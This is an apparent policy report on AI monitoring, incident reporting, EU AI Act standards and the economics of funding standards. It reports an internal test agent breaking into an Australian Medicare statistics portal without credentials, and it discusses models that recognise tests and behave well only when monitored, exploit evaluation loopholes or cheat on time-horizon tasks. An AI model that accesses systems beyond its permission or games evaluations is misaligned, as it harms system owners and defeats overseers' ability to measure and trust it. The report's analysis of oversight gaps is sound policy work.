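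For functionality, practitioners mostly wanted to know how to monitor, and less often what to monitor. The hospital knows it wants complete lists of medicines, but to find an omission it needs a correct list to compare with the letter. In live use, correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable.

The hospital could have a pharmacist check 200 letters a month. If 2% of letters normally contain an error, she will find about four. Finding eight might mean the error rate has doubled, but chance alone will produce eight or more in about one month in 20. Someone has to decide in advance whether eight is enough to call the developer. Workshop participants said they lacked this kind of threshold.

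Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the papers. Rao and colleagues think this may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. Workshop participants doubted that pop-up surveys would help much, because most users ignore them and those who reply are the unhappy ones.

Other problems affect every kind of monitoring. Participants lacked trusted standards and tools, and a measure that suits one use may be useless for another. Results vary between runs, and one participant complained that people ignore this uncertainty. Vendors release new features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them. Competition rewards speed, while monitoring costs money and needs experts who are hard to hire. Even willing researchers can face delays, as one participant said an organisation can take months to approve a field study.

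Although AI is widely used, basic questions about monitoring it remain open. Participants asked who should do the monitoring, who must fix the problems it finds, and whether "continuous" monitoring must literally be continuous. They also asked whether the level of risk should determine what to monitor, what should trigger a new evaluation, how monitoring differs from an audit, which tests still work after release, and how to combine automatic checks with human ones. The last two questions need research, but a standards committee could settle some of the others by agreeing on an answer. For example, it could decide whether a hospital or its supplier should be responsible for reporting a fault, which no experiment can determine.

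### What nobody knows, and what nobody shares

Rao and colleagues sort the problems into gaps, barriers and open questions, and say these categories overlap. For deciding what to fund or require, it is more useful to separate problems whose answer is unknown from those whose answer somebody knows but hasn't shared.

Several of the problems are technical, and standards committees can't solve them by voting. A model might behave well only when it detects monitoring, and researchers have no reliable way to catch this. Anthropic's Clio, a tool that finds patterns in how people use its models, cannot determine with certainty what a user intended. It is also unclear how an incident log could capture harm spread so thinly over thousands of people that none of them notices it.

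In other cases the information exists, but companies do not share it. Developers know what they trained a model on, the companies that deploy it know what they use it for, and both may know about failures that the press never reports. Participants said that companies had little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information was proprietary. Even a company that wants to share its logs may be unable to, because they contain personal data or because it has promised its business customers privacy.

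A standard could help by defining a summary that is safe to share. For example, the hospital could report the number of missing medicines per 10,000 letters, the model version and the date, without sending any patient records. The drawback is that summaries leave out detail. They would show that errors rose in March, but might not show that most of the affected patients had kidney disease.

Sharing information can also make a technical problem easier. In one exercise described in the NIST report, several teams tried to discover a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. An outside auditor may therefore be unable to solve a problem that someone with the right data could manage.

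### Why no party has the whole picture

In the hospital example, each organisation typically sees a different part of what the model does.

| Party | Usually sees | Usually doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | How it built and updated the model; some of the traffic through its service | What happens to the patients |
| Cloud host | Computing load, outages and some security events | Whether the letters are any good |
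| Software supplier | Its own prompts, the model's replies and customers' complaints | The training data and the details of an update |
| Doctors and patients | Individual mistakes | Whether the same mistake is happening elsewhere |
| Regulator | What others report or what it can demand | Most of the rest |

A developer doesn't know how customers use its model unless a company that deploys the model monitors that use and reports it to the developer. Even a hospital that monitors its own use of AI won't detect it if doctors paste notes into an AI service through personal accounts.

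With knowledge split like this, everyone may miss the link between a run of letters that omit blood thinners and a change to the model. Attaching the model's version number to every letter would be cheap and would at least let the hospital check whether errors rose after an update.

Monitoring is harder for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After the download, the developer may receive no logs and can't force users to update. One workshop participant called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Users can also retrain them for purposes the developer prohibits, and participants said many organisations don't monitor for this.

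The hospital itself might see more of how an open-weight model behaves, because it could run the model on its own machines and log everything. But nobody would see how the model behaves across all the hospitals using it. A monitoring standard for open-weight models would have to place most duties on whoever runs them, and give those organisations a common place to report faults and receive warnings.

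### The draft standards on logging

EN 304 223, the European cybersecurity standard, already requires operators to keep logs. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in much more detail. Its enquiry vote ran from November 2025 to February 2026, and it had reached the final draft by June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a German project page, already lists it as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", but that does not establish that ISO has published it.

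The enquiry version of CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lists events that can trigger a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, users' requests, signs of an attack, a decline in the model's performance and human intervention. It also has requirements for protecting logs and for giving outsiders access to them, which an auditor would need.

One of its examples of a log entry is a "user override". At the hospital, this could be a doctor adding the missing blood thinner to a letter. If the software recorded every correction, the supplier could compare how many doctors made before and after an update. This would be better than a survey because the doctor has to correct the letter anyway. But she may correct it in the hospital's own records system, where the AI software doesn't log the change.

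The draft leaves the most important choices to the organisation behind the system, which decides which events to log according to risk. The technical documentation must justify the criteria and recommend how often to monitor, but the draft does not specify how many overrides require action. One supplier could log every correction and another only attacks and software crashes, and both might conform if their risk assessments were plausible enough. According to the draft's introduction, this flexibility is needed because developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and because logging costs money and can slow the system down.

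A European companion draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), went out for public enquiry on 28 May 2026. It relies on ISO/IEC 24970 and links logging to the AI Act. It would require providers to design systems that automatically record events relevant to risk, major changes and monitoring after release, and to keep reassessing which events to log. Where the harm could be irreversible, providers would have to keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and its cause. This is better than a fixed retention period, because a patient may have a stroke months after the letter that caused it.

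### Reporting rules that don't match

Logs help only if someone acts on them, which for a serious fault usually means telling people outside the company. The AI Act's main monitoring and reporting provisions for high-risk systems are Articles 72 and 73. Article 72 requires providers to follow a monitoring plan to collect and review information on how their systems perform in use. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities.

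The EU has weakened the common format for the monitoring plans. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*). After amendments in July 2026, the Commission has to publish guidance instead (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). This gives companies more freedom but will make their plans harder to compare.

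The main requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment now begin on 2 December 2027. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the monitoring and reporting duties as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. The hospital's software may fall outside both groups, since drafting discharge letters is not obviously a high-risk use. That could change if regulators classed it as a medical device.

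Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover that duty, so it is of limited use to the frontier developer behind the hospital's software.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a voluntary common reporting framework that sets out what an incident report should contain. The European Commission wants its own approach to align with this framework and with the OECD's incident monitor (*AI Act*, 2025). The AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker are also public, but each has its own criteria for inclusion. Workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so the databases are a poor guide to how often AI fails.

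| Instrument | Status | What it covers | Reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Law; start date depends on the type of system | Experience with high-risk systems in use | None |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Law; start date depends on the type of system | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days |
| OECD common reporting framework | Voluntary | Incidents, and hazards that could lead to them | None |
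| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft, June 2026 | Events chosen according to risk | None |
| prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 | Events relevant to risk, major changes and monitoring | None |
| Public databases | Voluntary | Whatever meets each database's criteria | None |

The AI Act and the OECD define incidents differently, which would affect the hospital. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD's list of serious harms is similar, but the OECD also recognises less serious incidents, and hazards, which could plausibly cause harm but haven't yet. Its definitions cover harm from both the development and the use of an AI system.

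Suppose an AI system writes a letter that omits a patient's blood thinner, and a doctor corrects it. The AI Act would not count this as a serious incident, because nobody was harmed. The omission could be a hazard under the OECD's definitions, and the correction could be an override under the logging draft. The case would probably never appear in a public database. If nobody corrects the letter and the patient has a stroke, the omission could count as a serious incident under the Act, provided the system is high-risk and somebody connects the stroke to the letter.

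People working from the same definition may still disagree about what counts as "serious". *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies this as a problem, because national authorities need to apply the threshold in the same way. If the threshold is too low, they would receive too many reports of minor errors, such as letters that had to be corrected, and if it is too high, they would miss reports of near misses that could have warned them before someone died.

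The EU's deadlines for reporting an incident range from two to 15 days, depending on the incident's type and severity, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). If the provider doesn't respond to a deployer within 24 hours, the deployer must report the incident itself, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains. Authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures. activeMind.legal's *Article 73* shows that the AI Act requires some providers to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law if other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties on them. Two failures of the same system could therefore be reported to different authorities under different rules.

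These deadlines start only when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so they don't help if it hasn't noticed one. If a rule requires only reporting, a company that monitors badly has fewer incidents to report and may look safer than one that monitors well.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in a test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it moved on to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It made the server carry out its instructions without an account or password, and it read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

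OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days later. On 10 September, after another 29 days, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agency's security staff read the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

A detection standard would address the first delay, from June to August. It could require developers to monitor agents during tests and raise an alarm when one connects to something it shouldn't. OpenAI now does this, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, and says it told New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. This is only one case, but it suggests that much of the first delay occurred because OpenAI had not looked for the breach.

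Searching for past incidents is also expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of past data for similar incidents. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach might not have come to light without the company's email. An ordinary monitoring arrangement between developer and customer would have left out Services Australia, which was neither.

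A reporting standard would address the second delay, from August to September. OpenAI attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Developers need time to investigate, but the portal remained open to the same attack while OpenAI did so. A standard could require a short warning within, say, 48 hours and a full report later. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", and OpenAI said it would support mandatory reporting.

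The reporting standard should also specify whom to notify. OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and the message arrived at 2.42 in the morning. A designated contact and an agreed label for urgent cases might have saved a day or two of the nine that passed before the Prime Minister's office heard. The government itself caused most of the remaining delay, and preventing that would require a rule on how agencies pass on such warnings.

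The existing instruments might not have covered the breach even if Australia had adopted all of them. Under NIST's definition, post-deployment monitoring starts when a system is at least partly in operation, and this model was unreleased. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before release, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so lawyers could argue about whether a test on the live internet counts as real-world testing.

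The harm was also small. Services Australia rated the impact as low, and the incident probably would not have met the AI Act's threshold for a serious incident. But an agent that breaks into a government server and finds only statistics could find more sensitive data on the next one. A reporting standard would do better to make any unauthorised access reportable, whatever the agent finds and whether or not the developer has released the model.

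## Why have so few standards been agreed?

An agreed format for incident reports would have been useful after the Medicare breach. SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, is writing one, ISO/IEC 25870, which will set out the data that a report on an AI incident should contain. It was still in development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government portal Portail Qualité.

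By then SC 42 had published 44 standards and was developing another 48. JTC 21, the European committee that supports the AI Act, had published 18 and was developing 35. But few of these documents contain a test method or a limit that would help the hospital group compare two models. Five causes could explain this: unreliable tests, slow committees, secretive companies, scarce experts, and disagreement about what to standardise. Most of them affected Europe's attempt to write standards for the AI Act.

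### Unreliable tests

A measurement is ready to standardise when different laboratories can follow the same instructions and get the same result. AI evaluations do not yet seem to meet that test. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

Agreement between laboratories isn't enough either. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 2% of real conversations, but recognises 80% of test questions as tests and always behaves well on those. Every laboratory would measure a rate of about 0.4%, so a trial comparing their results would look like a success, but a standard based on it would consistently understate the real rate.

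The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, finds that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A testing method that was suitable for standardisation in 2024 may therefore no longer be good enough.

Benchmarks also contain mistakes, as the Princeton University researchers found with τ-bench. If 5% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%. A model that scores 97% has either memorised some of the mistakes or happens to share them. A standard that didn't allow the key to be corrected would rank that model above the perfect one for years.

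These problems hold back standards for evaluations much more than those for cybersecurity or post-deployment monitoring. An assessor can count the employees able to copy the model's weights, or check that every letter carries the model's version number, without knowing whether the model recognises tests.

Even in evaluation, weak science is a good reason for only some of the gaps. A committee could require all three of METR's figures to be reported without knowing which is right. Most of the Network's guidance could become binding in the same way, because a committee can vote to change "should" to "shall" without new experiments.

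### Slow committees and fast models

ISO and the IEC allow a project 36 months to reach the approval stage. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If the tasks kept tripling in length each year, they would be 27 times as long after 36 months, and a test built from half-hour tasks would be far too easy by the time it was published.

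European procedure has long fixed periods too. CEN-CENELEC's *Webinar for Standards Drafters* (2026) allows 25 weeks for an enquiry: five for editing, eight for translation and 12 for the ballot. The formal vote takes another 18 weeks, bringing the total to 43 weeks, excluding the time needed to deal with comments.

Committees can avoid much of this problem by keeping material that will go out of date out of the standard itself. A standard could specify how to choose tasks, count attempts and calculate the margin of error, while laboratories maintain the tasks in a separate, up-to-date collection.

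The slowness of standard-setting matters least for monitoring and ordinary security. A requirement to log who copied a model's weights, for example, will be as useful in 2030 as it is now. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum before the AI Act became law, concede that standard-setting is slow and bureaucratic but consider many government processes worse.

### What the companies keep to themselves

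Gekker and colleagues point out that AI development is concentrated in a few private laboratories. Those companies know which attacks they have faced, which safeguards failed and how often. They have commercial reasons to keep this information private, and sometimes good security reasons too.

A committee that wants to build on the companies' methods may therefore be unable to tell whether those methods work. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report on models that anyone can download, gives the example of Meta, which released its most advanced models at the time without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publish one.

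Secrecy hinders standard-setting most in post-deployment monitoring. Outside evaluators can pay for access to a model and test it themselves, but they can't pay to see the developer's incident log. Without data from these logs, a standards committee has little basis for judging how many false alarms are tolerable or how quickly a developer can realistically detect a fault.

The experts writing ISO/IEC 25870 can agree on a format for incident reports without anyone disclosing an incident. They can decide, for example, that a report should include the model's version and the time of the incident. Companies have also become somewhat more open. Twelve published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. O'Keefe and colleagues write that American law gives genuine standard-setting special protection from antitrust claims, so a standards committee is one of the safer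 places for rivals to discuss safety.

### Too few of the right experts

At a JTC 21 meeting in November 2025, the European Commission blamed the committee's delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). About 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for the meeting, so the committee had plenty of members but apparently too few who could write the difficult parts. The newsletter also asked for more contributions to the draft on datasets.

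The experts qualified to do the work have heavy workloads. ETUC reported that in March 2025 the committee issued a paper on managing the stress these workloads cause its experts. Luxembourg's national commission on AI has 28 delegates to follow the 83 projects that SC 42 and JTC 21 had in development in July 2026. That is about three projects per delegate, or slightly fewer because the committees share some.

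An employer that lends an engineer to a standards committee pays for work that its competitors can use, which encourages free riding. The employer loses most when few people have the engineer's skills. O'Keefe and colleagues want more safety researchers on committees, but warn that these researchers' time is valuable and should not be reallocated lightly. Evaluation probably suffers most, because few people know how to design a good test for dangerous capabilities, and committee work takes them away from improving the tests for months. Cybersecurity can draw on a much larger profession.

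Adding experts does not always make a committee faster. In December 2025 the European group on risk management was reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft, and with more members it might well have received more.

### Disagreement about what to standardise

Governments disagree about how far to regulate AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 64 signatories backed the final declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it. Özcan and colleagues found that the summit produced no common approach to the safety of advanced AI. The US had rescinded its main federal order on AI safety a month before the summit, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

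Developers also disagree about when it is safe to publish a model's weights. They have no common rule, so one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous. A standard would decide whether some companies could keep their business model, so companies are unlikely to agree on one.

Some object to technical committees making social policy. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards must not interfere with workers' rights or collective bargaining. This worry is reasonable when applied to monitoring, because if a hospital's software logs every correction a doctor makes, it collects evidence about the doctor as well as the model.

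Disagreement therefore most affects monitoring and the limits set in evaluations. It is mildest in cybersecurity, since almost every government wants its own companies' models protected from theft. Disagreement also doesn't have to block work on measurement. The US and the UK stayed out of the Paris declaration, but both belong to the Network, whose members agreed on testing guidance in July 2026. Their security agencies also published the 2023 guidelines that became the European standard EN 304 223.

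### Europe's late standards

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, according to The European Files. The standards were meant to support the AI Act, but the EU did not adopt the Act until 2024, so nobody knew its final wording when the request was made. The Commission later revised the request to match the Act.

The standards were due by August 2025. In April 2025, CEN-CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026.

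The deadline was probably never realistic. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), work on the risk management standard began on 9 April 2024, and the draft was due to be submitted for enquiry on 12 February 2025. With today's voting periods, the enquiry ballot and formal vote would have taken until at least September 2025, even if nobody had objected. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* shows that the enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, nearly 15 months late.

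According to CEN, the cybersecurity draft was eight months late (*prEN 18282*, 2026) and the logging draft more than 15 months late. In the table, the enquiry dates for these three drafts come from the original plans, and the other dates come from a calendar that JTC 21 adopted in late 2025.

| Document | Subject | Planned enquiry | Latest confirmed stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | — | Published July 2026 |
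| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 12 February 2025 | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026; publication forecast for 30 March 2027 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 27 August 2025 | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 February 2025 | Enquiry opened 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Transparency; human oversight | — | In development, July 2026 |
| Formerly prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 11 February 2026 | — |
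| prEN 18283 | Bias | — | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | — | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | February 2026 | In development, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating systems that process language | — | In development, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging (international) | — | Final draft, June 2026 |

ETUC describes how CEN and CENELEC responded with emergency measures in autumn 2025. On 30 September, their technical board stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. Two weeks later, it allowed drafts to skip the formal vote and told JTC 21 to set up small groups of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then receive those drafts "for information and final comments".

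Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, reported that specialists strongly opposed the decision and that critics said it broke the organisations' own rules. The law firm CMS relayed warnings from committee members that the decision could undermine consensus. The chair of JTC 21 drew up a plan that took the concerns into account, and CEN and CENELEC called the right to skip the vote "exceptional and temporary".

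There is little evidence that the measures saved much time. The logging draft was due to go to enquiry on 23 January 2026 under the new calendar, but it was four months late. EN 18286, the first standard to come out, seems to have had a formal vote anyway, and iTeh Standards records that vote as closing on 11 June 2026. Skipping the vote saves 18 weeks plus the time needed to deal with comments. That could still help the drafts now at enquiry, but it would not recover 15 months.

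In September 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council of the EU, asked the other member states whether the delay in the standards justified pausing the AI Act. They were divided, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*. On 19 November the Commission proposed that the rules on high-risk AI should apply only once standards and other support tools were available. This would have given companies that wanted to postpone the law a reason to slow down the standards, although there is no evidence that any tried.

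The European Union's final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Council of the EU (2026) approved it on 29 June 2026, about five weeks before the duties were originally due to begin. The Omnibus attributes the postponement both to the late standards and to national governments' delays in setting up authorities and conformity assessment arrangements, so the AI Act would probably have had problems even if JTC 21 had finished on time.

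### Science, procedure or politics?

EN 18286 took a year to gain legal force even after the working group had agreed on its text unanimously, which gives a rough idea of how long the procedure takes. The group agreed on the text on 14 October 2025, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 14 October 2026 as the date it took effect as a harmonised standard.

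The procedure can't have made the risk management draft 15 months late, because the draft hadn't yet reached the enquiry. The science is a poor explanation too, because the group avoided the hardest question of measurement. Its draft requires each provider to set its own criteria for acceptable risk and specifies no acceptable levels.

Disagreement is a more likely explanation, given the 400 requests for reconsideration. The AI Act also has requirements that engineers have little experience with. The draft covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and a committee could argue for a long time about whether an unfair job rejection is worse than a broken wrist. Smith attributes the delays partly to the lack of existing international work on some of what the Act requires. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, he also describes heated disputes over working methods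 and who could take part.

In late 2025 the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft and listed improvements needed before the standard could give companies a presumption of compliance, so the group rewrote it. The Commission now checks every draft it has requested before the draft goes to enquiry, which should at least reveal such problems earlier.

Gaps in the science probably matter most for the drafts on datasets and bias. The datasets draft has to define how to measure whether data are representative, complete and correct, and the bias draft has to define how to measure bias. As of July 2026, neither had a confirmed enquiry date.

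Procedural steps take up about a year of any European standard's development, which made the politically set deadline almost impossible to meet. Most of the further delay came from drafting, and disagreement, scarce expertise and the Commission's legal demands seem to have contributed more to it than gaps in the science.

Under the new dates, companies will have only about five months to prepare for the December deadline if the risk management standard appears on 30 March 2027 and the Commission takes three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286. Another delay as long as the first would push publication to mid-2028. The Commission is drafting guidelines to use if the standards are late again, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

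### Was ETSI faster because it asked for less?

ETSI took 25 months to go from the agencies' guidelines to a European standard on AI cybersecurity, and the last step took only eight months. JTC 21 started its cybersecurity standard in late 2024 and has not yet published it. Both drafts need the support of national standards bodies, so the difference needs explaining.

EN 304 223 was agreed partly because it was less ambitious than the JTC 21 draft. According to DIN, the draft is supposed to contain objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure adequately achieves its goal, which are much harder to agree on than the "proportionate protections" in EN 304 223.

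Even modest standards can take a long time to produce. The draft standard on risk management lets providers decide what level of risk is acceptable, yet it was 15 months late. EN 18286, which covers how an organisation manages quality, appeared more than three years after the Commission's request.

ETSI had two other advantages. The UK government had already done much of the drafting, and EN 304 223 doesn't give anyone a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Companies therefore had less at stake in the wording, and ETSI didn't need the Commission to accept the standard as a route to compliance. These advantages probably mattered at least as much as the low level of the requirements, though one case isn't enough to separate their effects.

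### The case for waiting

Having few standards may be right for now. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, and O'Keefe and colleagues say one drawback of standards is that they inherently favor uniformity over experiment. A commenter on their article, who wrote an earlier report on AI standards, adds that standards rarely influence the companies at the front of a field. They are more useful for spreading the leaders' practices to everyone else, so the leaders need good practices first.

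The model that recognises 80% of its tests shows how a standard could entrench a weak method. The standard would make 0.4% the official rate of dangerous advice. Developers would train models to do well on the standard test, and certification companies would buy equipment and train staff to run it. If the Commission then cited the standard, a company that followed it could be presumed to comply with the law. A laboratory that found a better method and measured the true rate of 2% would appear to be wrong.

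O'Keefe and colleagues argue against waiting until researchers have solved the safety problems and then expecting to "tack on" standardisation, because committees take years to recruit the people and earn the reputation they need. Bengio and colleagues warn that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm.

Committees should wait longer to set a standard when a mistake in it would do more harm. A needless field in an incident report wastes a few minutes and can be removed in the next edition, but a badly chosen pass mark for a dangerous-capability test could allow a dangerous model to be certified. Committees should therefore not set pass marks until the tests are much better, and legal presumptions that rest on those marks should come later still. In the meantime, committees can publish competing test methods as separate Technical Specifications.

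There is little reason to delay standards for formats, logs, access controls or containing a model during a test. By this reasoning, the incident report format should have been one of the first standards SC 42 finished. Instead, the committee published its management-system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023 and is still developing the format.

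## Should public money pay for standards?

SC 42 may have finished its management-system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, before its incident report format partly because more people could make money from it. Certification companies charge for audits against ISO/IEC 42001, and developers can advertise the certificate. A common format for incident reports would mostly help people who will never buy a standard, such as patients at the next hospital to use a faulty model.

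The argument for public funding goes like this:

1. Once a standard exists, everyone can use it, and one firm's use leaves just as much for the others.
2. Each firm therefore does best if other firms pay to have it written.
3. Much of the benefit goes to people outside the industry, so firms have little reason to count it when they decide what to spend.
4. Firms that do pay favour the parts of a standard that serve them.
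5. Firms will therefore leave some worthwhile standards unwritten and others incomplete.

Even if all five points are true, it doesn't follow that taxpayers should pay, because a compulsory levy on developers might fix the problem just as well.

### What economists say about standards

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. The title of economic historian Charles Kindleberger's 1983 article, *Standards as Public, Collective and Private Goods* (reprinted in *The Economics of Standards*), implies that not every standard is a public good. A free, published method for counting missing medicines would be one. If a consortium let only its members use the method, only they would benefit, and if a developer kept it secret, only that company would. The fee ISO charges for a copy of a standard also keeps some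 readers out.

Tassey's *Standardization in Technology-Based Markets* (1999) explains why test methods are especially likely to be underfunded. Tassey, then an economist at NIST, separates standards for part of a product, such as a computer's operating system, from "non-product" standards, such as methods of measurement. Companies fight over product standards because controlling one can give them a large advantage over their rivals. Non-product standards usually favour no single company, so they get less attention, although a whole industry's efficiency may depend on them. Without agreed tests, buyers and sellers argue over whether a product works as advertised, which raises prices and slows sales.

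Most AI evaluation methods are non-product standards, but they don't always affect competitors equally. For example, a committee's rule on how to score cheating could greatly raise or lower GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, so OpenAI would have a lot at stake. Developers might neglect the dull parts of a test method and argue hard over a few others.

Swann (2010) reviewed the evidence for the UK government in *The Economics of Standardization*. Studies of Britain, Germany, France, Canada and Australia suggest that growth in the number of standards may account for between an eighth and a quarter of productivity growth. Swann also cites German research that found larger benefits for the economy than for companies alone.

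These figures only weakly support spending on AI standards. The studies compare national totals, and economic growth might produce more standards as well as result from them. Besides, a test for whether a model helps someone make a weapon isn't meant to raise productivity. Swann more usefully advises that a government should have good reason to think the market has failed before it spends anything. Of the nine kinds of policy he considers, those with the strongest economic case include involving more of the affected people and linking standards work to research.

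### A test method that costs $3 million

Suppose a method for measuring how often AI models leave medicines out of discharge letters costs $3 million to develop. Ten developers would each gain $0.5 million from it, because hospitals would trust their products more and raise fewer disputes. The public would gain $20 million, mostly through fewer medical errors. These figures are invented to help show who would pay for the method.

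The method is worth $25 million in total, more than eight times its cost. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose $2.5 million, so none does. If all ten share the cost, each pays $0.3 million and makes a net gain of $0.2 million.

| Number of developers paying | Cost to each | Net gain to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 million | −$2.5 million |
| 6 | $0.5 million | 0 |
| 7 | $0.43 million | $0.07 million |
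| 9 | $0.33 million | $0.17 million |
| 10 | $0.3 million | $0.2 million |

A consortium of ten could therefore pay for the whole method without any public money. But it would be hard to hold together, because a developer that stays out while the other nine pay still gets the full $0.5 million. The project remains worthwhile for the rest as long as no more than three stay out, so each developer has a reason to wait and see whether the others go ahead.

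The ten developers could agree to cancel the project unless everyone pays. That threat isn't very convincing, because if one refused, the other nine would still gain by carrying on. They could also restrict the method to paying members. That would stop the free riding, but it would also shut out hospitals and independent laboratories, and the public would lose some of its $20 million.

Now suppose that $1 million of the cost pays for checking whether the model makes more mistakes in letters for patients who speak little English. This check provides $12 million of the public's benefit but gives the developers nothing. A consortium that acts in its members' interests will drop it to save each developer $0.1 million.

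A government could fix this for $1 million. If it paid the full $3 million, $2 million would replace money that a working consortium would have spent anyway. So it makes sense to find out what companies will pay for before spending public money on what they leave out. But companies have an incentive to understate their own gains, since a developer that says it wouldn't pay might get a subsidy.

Public funding may not be enough, though. If the extra check would embarrass the developers and cost each of them some sales, they would oppose it even if it were free. The government would then need votes on the committee, or a law or contract requiring the check.

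Governments can also free-ride. If the public's $20 million gain is spread equally over ten countries, each gains $2 million, so none has a reason to spend $3 million alone. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) links the choice between national, regional and global arrangements to the scope of the problem and the capacity of the institutions. This suggests that countries should share the funding of a test they could all use, although a very large country might gain enough to pay for it alone.

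### What will the auditors check?

Illinois requires annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and California is registering AI auditors. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all three.

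All of this creates demand for auditors, who need a standard to audit against. According to the accord's text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), auditors will assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If a company intends to check only 1% of its agents' connections to outside computers and does so, the control is operating as intended, however many break-ins it misses.

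Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The accord does say that it may make sense to turn its steps into law later.

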